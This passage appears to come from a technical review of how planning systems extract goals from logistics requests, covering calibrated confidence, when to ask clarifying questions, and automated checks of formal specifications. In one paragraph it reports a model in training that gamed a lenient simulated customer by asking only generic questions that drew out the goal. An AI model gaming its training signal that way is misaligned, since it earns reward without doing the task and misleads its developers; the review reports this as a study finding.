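The 90% guarantee is an average over all requests, including those the system asks about. A coordinator may care more about the requests that the system handles without asking. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the system finds a single reading for 40 and asks about the other 60. The guarantee allows 10 sets of readings that lack the correct one. If all 10 are among the 40, the system makes the wrong plan for a quarter of the requests it handles alone, and the guarantee still holds.

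The sampled past requests may also, by chance, be easier than the requests that follow, which makes the threshold too lenient. Ren and colleagues allow for this by using 400 examples and aiming higher than the rate they want to guarantee. By their formula, a developer who aims for 90% with 400 examples can be 99% sure of achieving at least about 86%. With 80 examples and an aim of 85%, that minimum is about 75%.

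New requests also have to resemble those used for calibration. Yuan and colleagues calibrated their system on 80 cases and tested it on 40 more, with instructions drawn from the same list, so their test met this condition by design. A company that calibrates on a quiet month can't assume the same for a storm, when coordinators write shorter messages, mention places that seldom appear in the records and make requests they have never made before.

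### The price in questions

A developer can make the guarantee as strong as they like by letting the system ask more questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) started with a small language model that moved an agent around a grid and handled objects, choosing one of six actions at each step. Before any training, the model was so often confident and wrong that its sets of possible actions had to include all six, so it met the guarantee only by asking a person for help at every step.

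Ordinary training on correct actions solved most of the problem. CoFineLLM adds a penalty whenever the set contains both the correct action and a strong alternative, which trains the model to keep fewer actions in the set. The table gives averages over three runs, each tested on 400 missions.

| Target | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions without questions, ordinary training | Missions without questions, CoFineLLM |
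|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Even a low rate of questions per step adds up over a mission. At the 95% target, CoFineLLM asked for help on fewer than one in ten steps, but half the missions included at least one question. In another test, with unfamiliar objects and a different grid, it completed 98.1% of 80 missions correctly, receiving help when it asked. That result is reassuring, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover tasks from a different source.

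Yuan and colleagues reduced unnecessary questions by asking the language model to consider what the person might mean before judging the options. Take the instruction to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". The model first lists the possible intentions, left and right, with a probability for each. It then judges the robot's options separately under each intention, and the software combines the results:

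P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention)

Suppose every movement the robot can produce ends in the right-hand hole. If there is a 10% chance that the person is left-handed, "none of the above" now gets a probability of about 10%. Asking the model directly might have given it a probability close to zero.

The robot then acts if one movement remains in the set and asks a question if several options remain. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and trains on the correction. Planning software could likewise ask questions only when a request is unclear, and report any goal that its domain model can't express.

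In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions about which bin a cup should go into, an earlier system without calibration chose a movement that failed in 8, compared with 2 for the calibrated system. Step-by-step reasoning was a poor substitute for considering the person's intentions, because it often led the model to classify nearly every instruction as ambiguous, and the robot then asked for clarification each time.

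### A confidence score for logistics requests

Yang and colleagues built an agent that applies confidence scores to logistics. Its first version, from July 2025, combined measures of uncertainty about individual tokens with a trained correction. A later version uses distance from known examples.

In the later version's tests, the agent sorts requests into three types. A *query* asks for information, an *update* changes the data and a *plan* request asks for a new plan. Yang and colleagues used 400 labelled examples to train a network that places requests of the same type close together in a mathematical space. They used another 200 to calibrate the score and 200 more to test the agent.

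When a new request arrives, the language model predicts its type. The network then places the request and the predicted type at a point in the space, and the software finds the nearest centre of a group. If *d* is the distance to that centre, the score is the proportion of calibration examples within *d* of the centre that belong to the centre's type:

p̂ = P(same type as the centre | distance ≤ d)

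Yang and colleagues calculate this from its opposite, the proportion of examples within *d* that belong to another type. Let F(d) be the proportion of other-type examples that are farther away than *d*, so that 1 − F(d) of them are inside. By Bayes' rule,

p̂ = 1 − (1 − F(d)) × P(other type) / P(distance ≤ d)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of the 200 calibration examples are plan requests and 120 are not. A new request is nearest to the centre of the plan group, and within its distance are 60 plan requests and 6 others:

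```
1 - F(d)            =   6 / 120 = 0.05
P(other type)       = 120 / 200 = 0.60
P(distance <= d)    =  66 / 200 = 0.33

score = 1 - (0.05 × 0.60) / 0.33 = 0.91
```

The formula looks more complicated than it is. The result is simply 60/66, the number of plan requests inside the distance divided by the number of all requests inside it. (The theorem in the paper omits the "1 −" at the start, which would give 0.09 here, the proportion of wrong types. The proof has the correct version.)

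If the score is below the acceptance threshold, the agent asks the user before any planning starts. This is better than acting on the first interpretation, because asking takes seconds and a wrong delivery can lead to deaths. Mistaking the type of request can also cause harm. If the coordinator asks what would happen if the Elm route closed, an agent that treats the question as an update could remove a usable route from the data. The scoring adds little delay. The full agent took 1.33 seconds per request, compared with 1.20 for the language model alone.

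Yang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the agent to see how much each one contributed.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.96 |
| Ordinary softmax confidence instead of the distance score | 0.92 |
| Standard training method for the space | 0.91 |
| Distance score in an untrained space | 0.81 |
| Tuned language model with its own confidence, no space | 0.75 |
| Language model without tuning | 0.73 |
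| Small classifier alone | 0.65 |

Softmax confidence is the probability a model gives to the type it has chosen. The trained space made a large difference and the formula a small one. On 200 requests, the gap between 0.96 and 0.92 would be eight requests, which could be chance. Yang and colleagues also used the scores to choose training examples for the language model, so some of the gain may come from better training rather than better judgement about when to ask.

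The accuracy figures also need careful reading because Yang and colleagues define accuracy as the proportion correct among the requests that the agent accepts, and they don't give the proportion accepted for each version in this comparison. An agent that accepted only the 50 easiest requests and got 48 right would also score 0.96, but it would ask the user about the other 150.

The full agent, which uses the small model GPT-4o-mini, also did better than GPT-5. Yang and colleagues conclude that good signals of uncertainty matter more than model size. The comparison can't support that, because the agent had learned from labelled examples of the same three types, while the larger models were used without tuning. The line between a query and an update is partly the company's convention, and a model that hasn't been given the convention will lose points even if it interprets the request correctly.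 To test their conclusion, the researchers would have to give the larger models the same examples.

The agent can also rewrite an unclear request to raise its score, but this can make the agent more confident about the wrong action. In one published example, a user writes that a blocking condition on the route between airports 1 and 5 "needs to be shown". The agent turns this into an instruction to mark the route as unavailable, and the score rises from 0.607 to 0.722. The user may well have meant that, but could also have been asking to display the blocked route.

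### Why the score is not a lower bound

Yang and colleagues present the score as a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the agent has understood the request type. The invented example shows why it isn't one. We can divide the 66 calibration examples within the distance into those well inside and those near the edge:

```
                 plan    other    proportion "plan"
well inside        55        1         0.98
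near the edge       5        5         0.50
all                60        6         0.91
```

The new request is at the edge, where only half of the known examples are plan requests. It still scores 0.91 because the score is an average that includes all the easy examples nearer the centre.

Every new request is at the edge of the region used to score it, because the software measures out to that request and no farther. The method uses distance because examples far from the centre are more likely to belong to another type. If that is true, the proportion of examples that belong to the type is lower at the edge than across the whole region, so the score tends to be too high and is closer to an upper bound than a lower one.

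Developers could count only the examples at about the same distance as the new request, but they would soon have too few for a precise estimate. If 5 out of 10 examples are plan requests, the true proportion could be anywhere between about 19% and 81%. Scores near the centre also rest on few examples. If only four calibration examples are closer to the centre than the new request and all four are plan requests, the score is 1.00, even though the true proportion could be as low as 47%. If no examples are closer to the centre, the formula divides by zero.

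The score can also be for the wrong type, because it measures how common the type of the nearest centre is, which may differ from the type the language model predicted. Suppose the model labels a request as an update, but the network places it close to the centre of the query group, where 95% of examples are queries. The agent could then change the data with a confidence of 95%, even though that score is evidence that the request is a query. To prevent this, the agent should ask the user whenever the two types disagree.

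### From a request type to a whole goal

Even a system that always identifies the request type correctly can miss part of the goal. For example, it can be 99% confident, and correct, that "Get the twelve pallets to Cedar before the storm" is a plan request, yet still drop the deadline. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that checks its confidence in each part of the goal, such as the destination and the deadline, but the published accuracy figures cover only the three request types.

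Confidence in a whole goal is usually lower than confidence in each part. A system that gets each of a goal's five parts right 97% of the time gets all five right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵) if the errors are independent. If they aren't, the figure could range from 85%, when no two errors occur on the same request, to 97%, when the errors always occur together.

Conformal prediction can be extended to whole formal statements. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "never let the medicines get warm". It builds each formula by putting a series of questions to a language model. When an answer is too uncertain, the system queries a second model and, if necessary, asks the user. Sundarsingh and colleagues report that the system achieves the user's chosen rate of correct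 translations, both in theory and in tests. A whole formula is much closer to what a planner needs than a choice between three labels, but the method doesn't help with hidden goals.

All these methods need labelled examples, and the number of examples limits how precisely anyone can estimate the error rate. Suppose a system makes no errors on 200 test requests. If its true error rate were *e*, the chance of this result would be (1 − e)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 1.5%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. If the system instead made 8 errors, an accuracy of 0.96, the result would be consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

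To show that a system makes fewer than one error in a thousand, a company would need to test it on about 3,000 labelled requests and find no errors. It would also have to repeat the test after changing the language model, as Yuan and colleagues recalibrate their robot after each round of training. The requests that matter most are usually rare. If only 20 of 200 test requests involve a storm, a perfect result on those 20 is still consistent with an error rate of up to 14% on storm requests.

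## Asking the user before planning

Yang and colleagues' agent asks the user whenever its confidence falls below an acceptance threshold. To set that threshold, a developer also needs to know how much harm a mistake would do and how much inconvenience a question would cause.

### When a question pays for itself

Suppose the goal a system has extracted has a probability *p* of being right, and the organisation loses *L* if it is wrong. A question costs *c*, which covers the coordinator's time and the delay to planning. If the system plans without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the organisation loses only *c*. Asking therefore pays when

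(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the acceptance threshold. If late pallets would ruin medicines worth 500,000 and a question costs 200, the threshold is

1 − 200/500,000 = 0.9996

The system should ask the user unless it expects to be wrong on fewer than one in 2,500 such requests. If the worst outcome were 1,000 in wasted freight, it could skip the same question when it expected to be wrong on fewer than one in five.

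Small calibration sets can't show that a system meets a threshold of 0.9996. A system that makes no errors on 200 test requests could still have an error rate of about 1.5%, which at these stakes is an expected loss of 7,500 per request, or 37 times what it costs to ask the question. To show that its system was reliable enough to skip the question, a company would need to test it on about 7,500 labelled requests without an error. Few companies will ever have that many requests where a mistake could ruin a shipment of medicines.

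In the highest-stakes cases, the system should ask every time, whatever its confidence score. It only needs to ask about the critical fields, which are the parts of the goal where a mistake could cause a large loss. For the pallet delivery, these are the destination, quantity, deadline and storage temperature. The system can confirm them in one line: "12 pallets to Cedar by 18:00, kept cold. Is that right?"

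A safe plan can make a question less valuable. In the earlier example, the system estimated a 79% chance of an unstated deadline. If it chooses the Elm route without asking, the pallets arrive in time, and at worst there was no deadline and Birch would have saved 15,000. The chance of that is 21%, so asking would save 0.21 × 15,000 = 3,150 on average. That is far more than 200, but far less than the 105,000 that the simple rule gives for a loss of 500,000.

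This more general quantity is the *value of information*, the expected result of the best plan after the user answers, minus that of the best plan now. By this measure, to plan without asking, the system needs to be at least 98.7% sure that there is a deadline or about 99.96% sure that there isn't.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models apply this rule. The model estimates how likely each possible intent is, then estimates how much the possible answers to each question would improve its final choice. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops when no question's value exceeds its penalty. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included confidence thresholds that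 the researchers had tuned for each task.

The method did worse when asking questions carried a high penalty. The table gives average scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of two guessing tasks, with 1 point for a correct animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
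| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, an agent that never asked questions scored 0, and the value-of-information agent scored lower. With accurate probabilities, the value-of-information rule would on average do at least as well as never asking, so the model must have overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals.

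A system can also act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the benefit of asking a question with the benefit of a later correction, an option that earlier work on clarification had neglected. Corrections are a good substitute for questions while the plan is still a draft, but not once it is being carried out, such as when pallets are already on their way.

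### Choosing the question

*Expected information gain* measures how much a question should reduce uncertainty about the goal. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). The calculation starts from a list of candidate goals and their probabilities. Suppose the coordinator types only, "Get the medical pallets from Alder to Cedar, there's a storm coming." With invented probabilities, the candidates might be:

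```
earliest arrival            direct flight   0.50
lowest cost, by 18:00       Elm             0.25
lowest cost, at any time    Birch           0.25
```

Uncertainty is measured as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in units called bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. Here

H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits

If the question is "Cost or speed?", the coordinator is equally likely to give either answer. "Speed" leaves one candidate and an entropy of 0, while "cost" leaves two equally likely candidates and an entropy of 1 bit. The expected entropy after the answer is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the expected information gain is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

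By contrast, the coordinator would answer yes to "Do you want the pallets to go to Cedar?" under all three goals. The probabilities would not change, so the entropy would stay at 1.5 bits and the gain would be zero. The measure gives higher scores to questions that split the candidates into balanced groups, according to *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026), a paper on image search.

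The most informative question isn't always the most useful, because entropy ignores money. Suppose that a late delivery still costs 500,000, and that a coordinator who wants the earliest arrival would value the direct flight at 4,000 more than Elm, after paying the extra fare. Without any answer, Elm is the best choice, and on average it falls short of the ideal plan by 5,750. Each question recovers part of that:

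| Question | Information gain | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want the pallets to go to Cedar?" | 0 bits | 0 |
| "Cost or speed?" | 1.00 bits | 2,000 |
| "Must they arrive by 18:00?" | 0.81 bits | 3,750 |
| "Direct, Elm or Birch?", with prices and arrival times | 1.50 bits | 5,750 |

The deadline question yields less information than "Cost or speed?" but saves more, because the answer shows when the cheap route is safe. The last question yields the most information and saves the most. It also suits people who don't think in terms of objectives. For example, a coordinator who sees "Birch, arrives 21:00" may remember that Cedar will be closed.

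Neither measure can reveal a goal missing from the list of candidates, so "Do the medicines need to stay cold?" would score zero. The question about Cedar also scores zero because the system is certain of the destination, though it could be wrong. A company that wants its system to confirm critical fields therefore needs a fixed rule for asking about them, because a calculation of information gain will tend to drop those questions.

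### Training a model to ask

Calculating the expected gain for every possible goal and answer is impractical when people can say anything. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to write useful questions. It worked alongside agents in τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests using software tools such as an order database. The researchers knew the customer's true goal during training, so they could score each question by how much more probable the goal's wording became, on average per token, once the model had read the question and the answer.

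In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of shoes. Asking whether she still wanted the grey leather pair scored −0.05 because she had already said so. Asking how she wanted to pay scored +0.65 because her answer included a gift card number that the system needed.

Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five different agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They report that average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them, though their results for the individual agents average 27.0%. The model asked about 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps in total. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions and slightly lowered success to 23.0%.

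The gain was 1.4 points on the retail tasks and 5.4 on the airline tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so 5.4 points is fewer than three tasks per agent, and the improvement is encouraging but not firmly established. The possible gain was also small. One of the agents succeeded on 18% of tasks when the customer gave it the full goal at the start, 15.4% when details were missing, and 17.8% with the trained model's questions. The questions made up for nearly all of the loss from missing details, but the agent still failed on about four in five tasks for other reasons.

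In the study's early trials, a language model played a cooperative customer who revealed the next part of the goal whenever the agent asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The model being trained soon asked little else. The researchers had to switch to a stricter simulated customer who answered vague questions with "No, that's all." A real coordinator who thinks every lorry is refrigerated would answer the same way.

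The other problem was that the model could ask questions only after the agent had used a tool. One customer wanted a better seat for up to $600, a limit that could have applied to the upgrade alone or to the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the model asked which the customer meant.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A single confidence score can be low because the task is hard or because the request is unclear. An agent choosing between forty similar routes may be unsure which is best even though it knows exactly what the coordinator wants, and asking a question won't help. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents separately rate their confidence in the next action and, from 0 to 1, how incomplete the request seemed before each step. The agent had to ask a question if it rated incompleteness at 0.5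 or above.

He tested five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks, with 100 tasks for each method and benchmark. He made half the requests incomplete by removing details such as a colour or where an object should go. The table shows how often the agents asked about the incomplete requests.

| Model | Household, one score | Household, two scores | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores |
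|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26% | 48% | 9% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 90% | 93% | 10% | 70% |
| GLM-4.7 | 5% | 61% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30% | 74% | 6% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 73% | 15% | 26% |

An agent can ask more often by asking about everything, so Matsnev also calculated F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary questions. On the household tasks, F1 averaged 0.39 with one score and 0.68 with two, an improvement of 73%. On the shopping tasks, it rose from 0.18 to 0.46.

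Asking better questions didn't improve task success. Whenever an agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full original goal, yet average success stayed at about 10% on the modified shopping tasks and fell from 41% to 37% on the modified household tasks. Across all five benchmarks, including three with no details removed, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev read through failed tasks and found agents that reasoned at length about whether the request was complete, then gave little thought to the action. This may be less of a problem in a planning pipeline, where the language model only has to extract the goal and a separate planner does the planning.

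### Objections to asking

Language models seldom ask clarifying questions on their own. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,832 factual questions, of which 58.5% were ambiguous. Without special instructions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 3% of the time. Instructions help some models more than others. GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of Matsnev's incomplete shopping requests, although its prompt told it when to ask. Developers can fix this by training models to ask, as in Deng and colleagues' study, or by using ordinary software to block the planner until the user has confirmed the critical fields.

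Models that do ask may ask about the wrong thing. Baan and colleagues had each model write ten answers to a question, read them and then decide whether to answer, ask or decline. This made the models more accurate, but only 55 to 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, close to the proportion in the whole test. When a model's answers conflicted, it sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain the conflict, for example by referring to film adaptations that don't exist. Extra questions can also do harm even when the answers are true. In Sikes and Sreedharan's experiments, answers often led the models to add goals that nobody wanted.

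A confident misreading is harder to deal with because it triggers no question. If a system gives "by six" a 99.99% chance of meaning 18:00, that reading passes even the strict threshold, and the coordinator who meant 06:00 is never asked. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that ten consistent answers can all be wrong. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate with every method on every benchmark. Asking the user to confirm the critical fields every time would catch this kind of error if the user reads the question, but none of these studies tested such a rule.

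The tests described so far give little evidence of how people react to questions. Deng and colleagues used language models to play the user, as did Baan and colleagues, and Matsnev used a script. Dong and colleagues chose for themselves how much a question burdens the user, and assumed that the tenth burdens them as much as the first, although real people tire. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of timing in long tasks, cites human experiments from 2004 and 2008 in which the effect of an interruption depended on when it came. That favours asking before planning, while the coordinator is still at the keyboard and thinking about the request.

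A person supervising many tasks has even less attention to give each one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation and treats searching for the missing fact as an alternative to asking, since a search leaves the person free to help with other tasks. Searching is also better when the user doesn't know the answer. For example, the coordinator may not know when Cedar will close, but the AI can find out from the forecast or the airfield's notices.

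Users can also give a wrong answer, which breaks the assumption behind the simple rule. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users' preferences, adds the chance of a wrong answer to the cost of asking. If that chance is *e* and the system always obeys the answer, asking pays only when

(1 − p)L > c + eL

If one answer in a hundred is careless, the threshold for the pallets falls from 0.9996 to 0.9896. Above that level, the system's reading is more reliable than the reply. The system can do better by combining its reading with the reply. Suppose it has good grounds for being 99.5% sure that there is a deadline, and the coordinator says there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a deadline is still about two in three, so the reply is more likely wrong than right. The system should ask again, because 500,000 is at stake.

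Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied real people in *Is That Clear?*, and their results are the strongest reason for caution. They gave 180 participants everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout.

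People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendations, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. Carelessness may not explain all of that difference, because the first group's recommendations matched the preferences they had just stated, while the other group received options chosen at random and so had more reason to ask for changes.

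More worryingly, participants who answered questions accepted a faulty recommendation 60% of the time when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also identified the fault less often in the covered parts, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. A coordinator who has just chosen between Elm and the direct flight may likewise assume that the system has the transport right, and overlook a wrong arrival time on the same line. Zheng and colleagues studied paid online participants making low-stakes decisions, so professionals handling medical supplies might check more carefully. But the participants felt better understood after answering questions, even when the recommendation broke one of their requirements.

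## Checking a goal without a reference answer

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people who had just answered questions were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation. It would therefore help if software could find faults in an extracted goal before a person has to. Benchmarks do this by comparing the goal with an expert's reference specification, but there is no reference for a request a coordinator has just typed. Parsers, planners and validators, the lower rungs on the ladder of tests, work without a reference but don't compare the goal with the request.

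A checker has to compare the request with something the system has or can produce, such as the specification, the plan, a translation of either into English, a set of test cases or an alternative specification. Each comparison needs a program that can interpret English, usually another language model.

### A critic that reads both texts

An LLM critic is a language model that reads the request and the specification and judges whether they match. Rosa and colleagues also give their critic the domain file and the results of the earlier checks. It returns a verdict, repair instructions and a list of issues, each with a severity, an explanation and the part of the file concerned.

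The prompt steers the critic towards acceptance. The critic must base every issue on explicit evidence and must not speculate about hidden intent. If a description is ambiguous, it should accept any file that matches one reasonable reading. If all automatic checks have succeeded, it should accept unless it can name a concrete contradiction or omission. These rules help prevent pointless repairs, but a critic that follows them would accept either 06:00 or 18:00 for "by six", and would never flag a need for refrigeration that the request didn't mention.

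To see how well the critic worked, Rosa and colleagues read 24 of the files themselves and judged whether each was faithful to its description.

| Critic's verdict | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic's verdict matched the human judgment in 13 of 24 cases. It carried almost no information, because 75% of the files the critic accepted were faithful, as were 67% of those it rejected. Accepting every file unread would have been right 17 times.

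The critic caught four of seven unfaithful files, but with so small a sample, that result is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere between about 18% and 90%. The critic was also GPT-4.1-mini, the same small model that wrote the files. The false rejections, however, were probably not due to chance. In two larger sets of problems, the pipeline rejected 22 of the 82 final GPT-4.1-mini files that had the same structure as the reference. The critic is the likely cause, since a file that reproduces the reference should pass the other checks.

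In one false rejection, the critic reported a contradiction because a file described a crate as both clear and on top of another crate, but "clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate. The false acceptances included the Rovers file that left out the instruction to minimise recharges. The prompt may have contributed to that mistake, because it doesn't mention the objective and includes a reminder that a PDDL problem "specifies only objects, initial state, and goal".

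Stronger models accepted nearly everything, including the four Planetarium files in which GPT-5.5 had described the wrong problem. Rosa and colleagues did not audit those verdicts. In the Planetarium run with Opus 4.7, two of 60 first drafts differed from the reference and none did after feedback, but the results don't show which check led to the repairs.

### Dividing the critic's job

One critic has to look for every kind of mistake at once. *OptArgus* divides the work among several agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions. They receive the problem description, the mathematical model and the solver code. A conductor decides which of four specialists to call:

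- The objective specialist checks that the model maximises or minimises the right quantity.
- The variable specialist checks what each quantity stands for and whether it must be a whole number.
- The constraint specialist looks for rules that are missing, weakened or applied at the wrong level.
- The implementation specialist checks that the code does what the mathematical model requires.

Each specialist returns the part of the model that may be wrong, a label from a list of 83 error types, a score and the supporting evidence. If a finding depends on another part of the model, the conductor can send it to a second specialist for review. Fixed rules then remove duplicates and rank the remaining findings. If there are none, the system reports no error. For the pallets, the constraint specialist would list the constraints the request calls for and should find that the model has none for the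 deadline.

The researchers compared this system with a single agent that had the same list of error types and ran on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On 484 correct models, the specialists reported no error 85% of the time, compared with 48% for the single agent. On 1,266 models with one planted error, the specialists' top finding was in the right family of errors 77% of the time and gave the exact error type 40% of the time, compared with 72% and 34% for the single agent. On 6,292 models written by 13 language models and labelled by experts, the specialists' F1 score for detecting an error was 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the single agent.

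Most of the benefit therefore comes from fewer false alarms, which matters because people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. But about one correct model in seven still triggered an alarm, and an F1 of 0.62 is too low for a system that has to catch a missing deadline by itself.

The expert labels also show that, for some of the 13 language models, up to 31.1% of the optimisation models that gave the correct optimal value still contained an error. The accuracy figures for the next two methods count any matching optimal value as correct, so they may be too high.

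### Turning the model and its answer back into words

Comparing English with mathematics is difficult, so a checker can first translate the mathematics back into English. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Opt-Verifier*, do this twice, once for the model and once for its solution. The steps are:

1. An agent reads the request and writes an outline of the problem. The outline names the general type, such as maximum flow, then the variant, then the individual constraints.
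2. A second agent writes the mathematical model from the request and the outline.
3. A third agent translates the model back into an outline, and a fourth compares the two outlines.
4. The solver runs. A fifth agent describes the solution in words, and a sixth judges whether it makes sense for the request.
5. A last agent revises the model using the comments from both checks.

The outline helps with rules that people take for granted. In an example about moving water between reservoirs, the description didn't say that water entering an intermediate reservoir must also leave it, so GPT-4o-mini left that rule out. It included the rule when asked to formulate the standard problem of that type. Relying on a standard problem can also add rules that don't belong, such as the requirement to visit every city in the purchasing problem.

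Describing the solution in words exposes other faults. In a warehouse problem, the solver's plan sent 90 units to a customer from a warehouse it had also marked as closed. The agent judging the solution inferred that the model lacked a constraint linking shipments to the decision to open a warehouse. If the real problem takes too long to solve, the software runs the same model on a small invented dataset, with perhaps 10 warehouses and 20 customers.

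The structure check may not catch a missing deadline in the pallet model, because the agent that writes the mathematical model works partly from the first outline. If that outline omits the deadline, the model may omit it too, and the outlines will match. The solution check compares the solution with the request itself. An agent that reads "the pallets reach Cedar at 21:00" beside "before the storm" has a good chance of noticing the problem if it knows when the storm arrives.

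Liu and colleagues measured what share of real language-model errors each check caught:

| Type of error | Structure check | Solution check |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 83% | 95% |
| Constraints | 67% | 79% |
| Objective | 89% | 94% |
| Parameter values | not reported | 72% |

The structure check missed a third of constraint errors, which include dropped deadlines. When it reported a constraint error, it was right 75% of the time.

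They also ran a test with planted errors, which is harder to interpret. They took 30 correct models and made 270 faulty ones by randomly deleting or rewriting variables and constraints. The two checks scored between 83% and 93%, depending on problem difficulty. But nine in ten models were faulty, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 90%. The structure check also had the true outline to compare with, which it wouldn't have in real use.

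The complete system raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 33% to 64%. On IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems, accuracy rose from 24% to 45%. Accuracy there was 29% without the structure check and 41% without the solution check, so both contributed. More than half the answers on IndustryOR were still wrong after both checks and the revision.

### Asking about small cases

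*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to replace one hard question for a language model with many easy ones. The model may struggle to judge a whole solver program, but it can easily tell whether 21 units of timber fit in a warehouse that holds 200,000.

In their timber example, a program wrongly divides the warehouse's capacity by 10,000, which leaves room for only 20 units. The solver finds cases with 19, 20 and 21 units, the last of which exceeds the program's limit. The language model receives the problem description and the three cases, but not the program, and classifies all three as allowed. The disagreement over 21 units exposes the error.

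The full procedure starts with up to ten candidate programs. For each constraint in a program, the solver looks for a case that satisfies it with room to spare, a case exactly at the limit and a case that breaks it. To judge each case, the language model writes a short program from the description that tests the values. Next, the solver finds the best plan, and the software hides one value at a time for the language model to work out from the others. Finally, the software hides every value, so the language model has to solve the whole problem. The procedure selects the candidate whose solver results agree most with the language model's answers. A separate check of whether each quantity should be a whole number breaks ties.

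Suppose a candidate for the pallet request requires arrival before 17:00 instead of 18:00. The solver produces an arrival at 17:30, which the candidate forbids. The language model classifies that arrival as allowed by the request, and the mismatch reveals the mistake. If the candidate has no deadline, the solver has none to test. Abdul Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't cover requirements that a program omits entirely. The language model's answer might still reveal the missing deadline if another test case happened to include an arrival at 21:00.

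With GPT-4o, the method raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.6% to 65.5%. It also identifies a group of "fully verified" programs, for which the language model agreed with the solver on every question. The published percentages imply these numbers for GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | Problems | Correct answers | Fully verified | Verified but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 269 | 237 | 82 | 6 |
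| NLP4LP | 62 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| ComplexOR | 17 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| IndustryOR | 96 | 44 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 444 | 326 | 111 | 9 |

About 8% of the fully verified answers were wrong, compared with 27% of all answers. Full verification is therefore a useful signal, and much better than the verdicts in Rosa and colleagues' audit. But it covered only 102 of the 326 correct answers, so people would still have to check most of them. An error rate of 8% is also far too high for a delivery of medicines to go ahead unchecked.

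### Choosing among several readings

The methods so far look for the best version of one interpretation. An ambiguous request may have several interpretations, and a single expert who checks the formalisation may choose one the user didn't intend. In *Planning in the Dark*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) give the example of a request to manage books, where one person may want the books on any free shelf as fast as possible and another may want them sorted.

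Their pipeline keeps many candidates. It formalises the actions in a domain model, not the goal, but the steps could apply to goals as well:

1. Several copies of a language model, set to give varied answers, each write a formal definition of every action. With ten copies and five actions, the definitions can combine into 10⁵ = 100,000 domain models.
2. A sentence encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, compares each definition with its English description. The software drops definitions whose score is below a threshold. If three remain for each action, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations.
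3. A planner looks for a plan with each combination and discards those for which no plan exists.
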